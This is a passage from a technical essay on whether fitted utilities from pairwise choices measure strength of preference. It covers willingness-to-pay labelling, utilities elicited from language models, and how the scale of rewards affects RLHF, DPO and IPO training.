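| C | 69% | 31% | 0.5 | 1 |

Direct comparisons between A and B would split evenly and could not reveal that people disagree more about B.

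Anchors, like pairwise choices, only work if people's answers are noisy. If everyone judges a response good, both probabilities are 100% and the formulas give no finite value. The method also assumes that the distance from "acceptable" to "good" is the same for a poem as for medical advice. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, and set the standards at fixed percentiles of those scores. This improved predictions on four data sets in which people often disagreed. But the common scale came from the outside scorer, so the original problem remains if that scorer learned its scale from pairwise choices.

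### Willingness to pay

Money is an existing scale for measuring strength of preference. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, propose asking people how much they would pay to replace a worse response with a better one. Their argument starts with two language models. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B improves the spelling or style on two others. B wins on two of the three prompts, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each of the other improvements 0.2, A is far better.

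No training method can reliably find the best model from data that show only which response is better on each prompt. The proof uses two models, one better on the first prompt and the other better on the second. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, but one considers the first prompt more important and the other the second. Their data are identical, so any method selects the same model for both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them.

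The Bradley–Terry model runs into the same problem that Davidson and Marschak did with sums of money, even though it appears to escape this result by inferring strength from choice frequencies. Almost everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and almost everyone would choose accurate medical advice over dangerous advice, so the model assigns about the same value to both improvements.

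The theorem applies to comparisons within a prompt. A developer could reveal which prompts matter more by choosing between whole models, even if those choices were deterministic. Choices between lotteries work the same way, because a model that will face an unknown prompt is like a gamble on which prompt comes up. Whitfill and Slocum use this analogy to show that the developer's preferences have a cardinal utility. But comparing whole models takes a long time, so they use money instead.

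Five labellers stated their willingness to pay for over 25,000 pairs of responses. This took them about 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing. Whitfill and Slocum then fit rewards r by least squares, where w is the amount someone would pay to replace response y with y′:

r̂ = the r that minimises Σ (r(y′) − r(y) − w)²

This fit needs no penalty to keep the gaps finite. If someone says an improvement is worth £5, a gap of 10 fits worse than a gap of 5, however consistent the answers are.

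Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on stated amounts and another only on choices. On held-out pairs, the first model's mean squared error against the stated amounts was 56% lower. This shows that the amounts contain information that the Bradley–Terry gaps lack, but not that they measure strength of preference correctly, since the test used the same kind of answer as the training. Whitfill and Slocum also argue against the Bradley–Terry model because the stated amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. That argument is weak, because the model makes an assumption about the noise within each pair but none about how gaps are distributed across pairs.

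A better test compares the stated amounts with a different kind of judgement. The researchers asked labellers which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed on three prompts. Training on stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for direct preference optimisation, a standard method that uses only choices. The two methods favoured different models in 48 cases, and training on amounts matched the labeller's choice in 92% of these. The researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, so the difference may be somewhat inflated.

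The researchers then trained a chatbot with each method. The two versions agreed with the labellers' choices about equally often, 51.6% of the time with the amounts and 51.1% without. When each case was weighted by the stated amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The chatbot trained on amounts did worse on cases that differed mainly in style (56% against 67%), having learned, as intended, to prioritise improvements with higher stated amounts.

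Money is an imperfect scale. The method assumes that an extra pound is worth the same however much someone has, so it cannot measure the utility of money. Anyone would pay up to £10 to exchange £10 for £20, and up to £10 to exchange £20 for £30, so the method would show everyone's utility rising in equal steps. Rich people can also afford to pay more for the same benefit. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes the effect of differences in wealth but also any real differences in how much people care. The labellers never had to pay, although research on other goods has found that hypothetical and real payments are fairly similar. They agreed with each other only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples.

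### Do fitted gaps match other measures?

If choice frequencies measure strength of preference, the resulting utilities should agree with these other kinds of data, and there is some evidence from people that they do. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people bets. When someone accepted a bet about half the time, Mosteller and Nogee treated the person as indifferent and used the bet to calculate utilities for sums of money. In the remaining choices, people picked the option with the higher utility more often when the difference in utility was larger. Later studies fitted utilities to choices about risk and delay with a logistic curve, and found that people decided faster when the fitted difference was larger.

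These results support using the fitted utility gaps to rank preferences by strength. They don't show that a gap of 2 represents a preference twice as strong as a gap of 1, because any measure that rises with strength of preference would produce the same pattern. The results also come from choices that people sometimes reverse, so they provide little evidence about preferences that never vary.

### Utilities of language models

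In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied the same methods to the preferences of language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, usually repeating each prompt ten times, and presented the options in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstone model with a separate mean and variance for each outcome.

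The fit predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and circular preferences became rarer with size, falling below 1% of triples for the largest models. Both findings concern the ranking of options. The larger models were also more decisive, which makes the spacing between their utilities harder to measure, because ten identical answers are compatible with any choice probability above 74%. The researchers reduced this problem by concentrating on pairs with similar fitted utilities, where the answers were more likely to vary.

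Even where answers vary, the variation may come from a tendency to choose one letter rather than from noise in perceived utility. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever order the outcomes were listed in, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, and averaging the two orders turns it into a 50% choice rate. The fitted utilities then predicted other choices better, which supports that interpretation. But if, for each pair, a model either always chose the same outcome or always gave the same letter, every choice rate would be 0%, 50% or 100%. Such data could show which outcomes were better, worse or equal, but not how far apart they were.

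In the paper's most relevant test, the researchers fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, as for any other outcome, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The holidaymaker's fitted utilities of 0, 1 and 3 imply a utility of 1.5 for an even chance of Amsterdam or Cardiff, so the holidaymaker should usually choose this lottery over Bangkok, which has a utility of 1. If the holidaymaker usually chose Bangkok, the test would fail because the spacing from choice frequencies would conflict with the spacing from lotteries.

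The average discrepancy shrank as the language models became more capable, both for lotteries with stated probabilities and for uncertain events, such as an election, where the model had to judge the probabilities itself. This is evidence that the fitted spacing is more than a product of the fitting method, because an arbitrary relabelling of the utilities would usually break the agreement. But the discrepancy did not vanish, and a model trained on a lot of text about expected value may simply apply the rule when it sees a lottery.

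The paper became best known for its *exchange rates*. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare different numbers of people, such as N people from a given country whom someone saves from a terminal illness. For each country X they fitted a curve

U_X(N) = a_X·ln N + b_X

and calculated which numbers had equal utility. They reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for the life of one atheist.

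The spacing problem has limited effect on an exchange rate. If ten lives of one kind are exactly as good as one of another, they remain so under any change to the utility numbers that preserves the ranking. The same is true of the price of a commuter's minute. The spacing matters only because the researchers used the logarithmic curve to interpolate between the quantities they had asked about. They excluded cases in which the curve fitted badly.

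The wording of the question is a more serious problem. The prompt asks which of two "implied" states of the world the model would prefer. Critics argued online that a model might take this as asking which piece of news is better, not whom to save. One of them reran part of the experiment with prompts that also stated what happened to the other group, for example that 600 Christians survive and 500 Muslims die. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini then showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities. The paper's lead author replied that the news-like wording was deliberate and that the preferences were stable under other changes of wording. But the author also reported that exchange rates moved much closer to one when models reasoned before answering.

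Mazeika and colleagues tested several variations and found that utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different labels for the options, and long software logs placed before the question. These correlations are evidence that the utilities are stable overall, but they don't establish the size of any particular exchange rate, which can change a lot even when the correlation is high. Because the curve is logarithmic, the exchange rate grows exponentially with the gap between two countries. If a is 1 and the gap is 2.3, the exchange rate is 10 to 1, and halving the gap reduces it to about 3 to 1.

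### Stated prices and effort

Asking a language model for amounts of money doesn't guarantee a consistent scale either. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a written description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and asked for the most that person would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another. If a model's answers to the first question are $300 for one room and $200 for another, its answer to the second should be that a $100 price difference makes them equally good.

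The researchers asked each question 15 times and looked for the dollar values that best fitted all the average answers. For each model, no single set of values could explain all its answers. The typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons.

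Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, and the prices people state also depend on how researchers ask for them. The errors for flights and apartments are small enough that a single utility function might still be a useful approximation. For hotels, a least-squares fit like Whitfill and Slocum's would return definite utilities, but these utilities would depend heavily on the kind of question the analyst used.

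Another way to test strength of preference is to see whether it affects effort. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstone utilities to the choices of seven language models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking for half of the entries and from the bottom third for the other half. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

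Entries with high-utility outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since entries written after a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time against entries written without that instruction. Outcomes did matter in some cases, such as when the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor.

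The utilities in this experiment therefore predicted further choices of the same kind but not effort. This doesn't refute the rankings, because a person who works no harder for a large reward than for a small one may still prefer the large one. But it removes one possible way to check the spacing between utilities. If effort had risen with utility, Zhou and Ackerman could have tested whether twice the gap in utility produced a larger difference in quality, but even outcomes from opposite ends of the ranking made no measurable difference.

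## When the scale of utility matters: training language models on preferences

If the holidaymaker only books one of the three cities, the ranking is enough. Cardiff is the best choice whether its utility is 3 or 3,000. The ranking is also enough when a language model writes several responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The size of the gaps between utilities matters when someone averages utilities, weighs a gain for one person against a loss for another, or balances utility against another goal. Developers of language models face this last problem whenever they train a model to earn high rewards without changing it too much.

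### Balancing reward against a penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between responses, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then adjust the language model to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here π is the *policy*, the probability the model gives to each response, and π_ref is the policy of a reference model, usually the same model before this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π. The positive number β sets the weight of the penalty and is unrelated to the rationality level, which is also written β.

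The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, divide the objective by β and write r(y)/β as the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β). The reward and the penalty then combine into

Σ π(y) log( π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / π(y) ) = log Z − KL(π, π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the only maximum. For any two responses a and b to the same prompt, Z cancels:

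π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) · e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Suppose people prefer one response to another, and the reference model gives the preferred response 1% of the time and the worse one 99% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model gives the preferred response.

| Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9% | 1.5% |
| 4.6 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 6.9% |

All three gaps give the same ranking, but at β = 1 a gap of 2 leaves the preferred response rare and a gap of 10 makes it almost certain. Without the penalty, the size of the gap would not matter. The best policy would then always give the response with the highest reward, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains.

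The formula depends only on the ratio of the gap to β, so a developer whose rewards are all five times too large can correct this by making β five times larger. But the same β applies to every prompt. If the reward model gives a gap of 2 on one prompt and 10 on another, even though people care equally about both, no choice of β treats the two prompts alike.

Changing β can't correct the spacing between rewards either. Suppose the reference model gives response A 1% of the time, B 9% and C 90%, and that A has a reward of 4 and C a reward of 0. With β at 1, the trained model depends heavily on where B's reward lies between 0 and 4.

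| Reward of B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 14% | 53% |
| 3 | 17% | 56% | 28% |

### Deterministic preferences and the penalty

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the penalty in this procedure weakens as preferences become more consistent. If people always prefer a to b, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap. The formula then gives b a probability of zero, however large the developer makes β to keep the model close to the reference.

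Sparse data have the same effect, because a few noisy answers often agree by chance. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) note that developers typically have only one comparison per prompt, so almost every preference looks deterministic.

Azar and colleagues were mainly concerned with direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which skips the reward model. DPO turns the formula for the best policy around, so that the reward of a response is β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The language model can then serve as its own reward model, and developers train it directly on people's choices with the loss

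loss = −log F(β·h)

h = log(π(winner)/π(loser)) − log(π_ref(winner)/π_ref(loser))

F is the logistic function, and h measures how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. If one response is preferred in every comparison with another, increasing h always lowers the loss, so the best policy never produces the rejected response.

Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and the two-step procedure have the same best policy whenever the Bradley–Terry model has a best fit, even if that fit is poor. When no best fit exists, the two methods differ in practice because developers usually regularise the reward model or stop fitting it early. This keeps the differences between its rewards finite, so the penalty on the policy still works. DPO does not train a separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

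Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods also differ when the reference model favours the worse response too strongly, as in the 1% example with a gap of 2. However, Azar and colleagues' proof doesn't require a good reference model. With enough noisy answers, both methods would raise the preferred response's probability to 7%. Yang and colleagues are right that a falling DPO loss doesn't show that the preferred response has become the more likely one, since its probability only has to rise relative to the other response's.

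To demonstrate the problem with deterministic preferences, Azar and colleagues trained tiny policies that chose among three responses. The data contained one comparison for each pair, with A beating B, B beating C and A beating C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on A for every value of β they tried. They also found that DPO drives the probability of a response with no wins to zero. They expect this second problem to be more common in real data, because a model can write so many responses that most appear in only one or two comparisons.

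### The same target for every pair

Their remedy starts from a more general objective, which replaces the reward with the average of Ψ(p). Here p is the probability that people prefer the response to another one drawn from the data, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this is the usual objective. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% then counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Azar and colleagues doubt that this is desirable, so they set Ψ(p) = p instead. The reward is then the response's average chance of winning, which can't exceed 1, so β always limits how far the policy moves.

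They call this method identity preference optimisation, or IPO, and show that developers can train a model this way by minimising

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

averaged over the answers. DPO lowers its loss by making h as large as possible, whereas IPO has a target of 1/(2β) and also penalises overshooting it. With two responses that the reference model gives equally often, and a deterministic preference between them, the better response ends up with a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1.

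IPO aims for the same change in log-odds for every pair, however strongly people prefer one response to the other. The target is the same whether the worse response contains a misplaced comma or dangerous medical advice. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that a uniform target amplifies small differences in reward and damps large ones. To set different targets, a developer would need other data, such as willingness to pay.

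With three or more responses, a consistent ranking makes the targets conflict. Write t for the target, and x and y for the fitted values of h between A and B and between B and C. The value between A and C must be x + y, so the loss is proportional to

(x − t)² + (y − t)² + (x + y − t)²

If both neighbouring gaps equal t, the gap between A and C is 2t, twice its target. By symmetry x = y at the minimum, and setting the derivative to zero gives x = 2t/3, so neighbours are 2t/3 apart and A and C are 4t/3 apart. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) gives the general solution for policies that depend on a weighted sum of features.

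The table shows the resulting probabilities when the reference model gives all three responses equally often. DPO would give 100%, 0% and 0% in every row.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 33% | 32% |
| 1 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 3% | 0.1% |

This agrees with the three-response experiment, in which IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. But the rewards are again equally spaced, as under a ridge penalty, because each response's reward depends only on its share of wins. With n responses and one answer per pair, neighbouring rewards are 2t/n apart, so going from three responses to ten shrinks the gap from two thirds of the target to one fifth.

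The steps also depend on how often each response appears in the data. If people always follow the ranking and both responses in a pair are drawn independently, the step between two neighbours in the ranking is their combined share of the data divided by 2β. If C makes up 80% of the data and A and B make up 10% each, the step between B and C is 4.5 times the step between A and B.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, study a version in which the model being trained also generates the responses. The reward of a response is then its chance of being preferred to a response from the current model. Once the model gives A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, the target gap between A and B is 9.5 times the one between B and C, although people's preferences haven't changed.

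IPO also limits only the relative probability of the two responses in a pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that this does not keep the policy as a whole close to the reference. In an example from Azar and colleagues, the data never include C. If A is always preferred to B and β is 1, probabilities of 33%, 20% and 47% for A, B and C fit the data as well as 3.3%, 2% and 94.7%. As with the cities on two continents, the data do not determine the constant between options that nobody has compared.

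The limit can also be too strict. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO makes the preferred response the more likely one only if the target is larger than the reference model's bias against it. When the reference model gives that response 1% of the time, the bias is log 99, or 4.6, so β must be below about 0.11. IPO lets developers control how far the policy moves, but they still have to judge how far it should move.

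### Remedies for reward models

Developers who keep a separate reward model can regularise it instead. Some methods remove an arbitrary constant from the rewards, while others limit the scale of the rewards or change how quickly different gaps between them grow.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median of their scores. Because only differences between rewards affect the Bradley–Terry loss, each model may add a different constant to its scores for a prompt. If one of three models adds 10 to its scores and another subtracts 10, the median will nearly always be the score of the remaining model, and the other two will have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the sum of the two rewards in each pair:

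η · (r(winner) + r(loser))²

where η is a small positive number. With one pair per prompt, this fixes the constant but not the scale, because rewards of 1 and −1 have the same sum as rewards of 100 and −100. If people have compared every pair among n responses to a prompt, the penalty does limit the scale when n is at least 3, since adding it up over the pairs gives

Σ_{i<j} (r_i + r_j)² = (n − 2) Σ r_i² + (Σ r_i)²

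This contains a ridge penalty, and so brings back the equal or nearly equal steps.

The paper's main experiments concern the ensembles, not the penalty itself. Ensembles were more robust than single reward models but still shared some errors. Reward models with nearly identical accuracy on familiar data could disagree on other data. When two models started from different pretraining runs, they chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time, on both summaries and chatbot conversations. So the choices used for training may not determine even the ranking of responses outside the training data.

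In 2025, Jiwoo Hong, Noah Lee and colleagues proposed *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation*, which applies the same idea to all the rewards in a training batch together. Within a batch, a constant of 5 added to one prompt's rewards can cancel a constant of −5 added to another's. Because batches are random, the same prompts rarely appear together again, so the penalty still discourages such constants, though less directly than a penalty on each pair. It doesn't fix the scale when each prompt has one pair, because raising one reward and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the sum at zero.

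*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines how fast the gaps grow. A reward model represents each response as a long list of numbers and computes the reward from a weighted sum of them. The paper shows that the size of a training update depends on how wrong the predicted preference is and how far apart the two responses' lists are. A refusal and a harmful answer have very different representations, so they produce a large update. Two programs that differ by one mistake have similar representations and produce a small one, even if the model is equally wrong about both pairs. The proposed method, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its representations, relative to a running average.

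NormBT improved ranking accuracy by more than 5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better response higher. The method doesn't make the best-fitting gap finite, because multiplying a loss by a positive number doesn't give it a minimum. It also has little effect on the final spacing if training continues for long enough. At large gaps the loss is close to e^(−gap), so giving a pair ten times the weight has the same effect as shifting its gap by log 10, or about 2.3.

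The Bayesian reward model of Hong and colleagues does guarantee a finite optimum. For each pair it produces a probability that people prefer one response and a level of confidence in that probability. A penalty with weight λ pulls both towards a uniform prior, under which every probability is equally likely. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss for each pair then has exactly one minimum, at

probability = (1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ)

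which corresponds to a reward gap of log(1 + 1/λ). This is the estimate that Glickman's pseudo-games would give after 1/λ real wins and one imaginary win in each direction. The gap is 0.69 with λ at 1 and 2.40 with λ at 0.1, for every pair. As with IPO, the targets conflict when people rank three responses consistently.

The model also receives examples of people's choices before it evaluates a new pair. During training, Hong and colleagues divide λ by the number of examples. With λ at 0.1, the target gap rises from 2.40 with one example to 5.08 with 16, regardless of how strong the preference is.

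The penalty did help the model to reproduce mixed preferences. Hong and colleagues reversed the preference in some of the examples, then compared the share of examples reversed with the share of the model's judgements that followed the reversed preference. With 32 examples, the two shares differed on average by 26 percentage points for a Bradley–Terry model given the same examples, 25 for the new model without the penalty, and 10 with it. This test measures whether the model gets the proportions of choices right, which is useful when preferences vary, but it provides no evidence about the distances between options when preferences don't vary.

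| Method | Constant for each prompt | Scale, with one pair per prompt | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each pair's sum | Fixed at zero sum | Not fixed | Not measured |
| Batch-wise sum to zero | Pulled towards zero sum | Not fixed | Not measured |
| NormBT | Not fixed | Not fixed | Alters how fast gaps grow |
| Bayesian reward model | Not fixed | Set by the prior and λ | Same target for every pair |

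### Direct preference optimisation in practice and theory

Real DPO training stops long before the gaps become infinite, so the stopping point helps to determine the scale. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, treats training as finished when the slope of the loss falls below some small tolerance ε. For a pair whose winner never loses, the slope is β·F(−β·h), and setting this equal to ε gives

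h = (1/β) · log(β/ε − 1)

With ε at 0.01, h is 4.6 at β = 1 and 22 at β = 0.1. It peaks at about 28 when β is near 0.046, and is zero once β is 0.02 or less, because the slope starts at or below the tolerance. Below the peak, a smaller β keeps the model closer to the reference, which is the opposite of what developers usually expect.

Kruzhilov found this pattern when training a four-billion-parameter Qwen model at a fixed learning rate. The divergence from the reference model was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, but the model barely moved at the smallest values. Optimisers that adapt their step size partly hide the effect. Kruzhilov also notes that the β in DPO combines the weight of the penalty with the size of the noise in people's answers, so a developer who sets β makes an assumption about both. The paper proposes a rescaled loss that separates β from the speed of training.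 This loss has the same optimum as DPO, so the optimal gap for a deterministic pair is still infinite.

DPO can improve a model even though its optimum is infinite. Yang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with several methods and tested each version on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a model's responses beat those of a baseline. After adjusting for length, DPO won 25.1% of the time and IPO 20.4%, compared with 13.5% before preference training. On a second benchmark, DPO scored 28.9% and IPO 26.9%, a difference within the margin of error. These results come from one model and one set of training choices, but they provide no evidence that IPO's finite target produces better responses.

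DPO can still fail in the way the theory predicts. Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and colleagues in which DPO's implied rewards grew towards infinity and even preferred responses ended up with almost no probability. This can happen because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities in each pair. If the preferred response falls from 10% to 0.1% and the other from 10% to 0.00001%, the ratio improves ten-thousandfold, while nearly all of their probability moves to responses that nobody has judged.

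Recent theorems about DPO often exclude deterministic preferences or infinite gaps by assumption. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) considers only policies whose relevant log-ratios are all finite. Yang and colleagues infer from a low training loss that the policy is close to the best one, assuming that no fitted preference probability is 0 or 1. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, make a similar assumption about people's true preferences and leave relaxing it to future work.

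Wills and colleagues need the assumption because they measure the Bradley–Terry model's misfit by how far the log-odds are from adding up, as they did for curry, pasta and soup. For a deterministic ranking, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are infinity, infinity and minus infinity, and their sum is undefined.

One of their results holds without the assumption. They define *contextual preference accuracy* as how often training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. They prove that this accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. For example, if the average loss is within 0.005 of its lower limit, the accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the best. The bound also applies to deterministic preferences, because the accuracy depends only on which response becomes more probable relative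 to the other.

Some of their other results use clipped scores, which must lie between −c and c. If we have one answer for each pair of A, B and C, and the answers are consistent, the loss under this limit is lowest when A scores c, B scores 0 and C scores −c. The analyst's choice of c then sets the scale, and the steps between scores are equal again.
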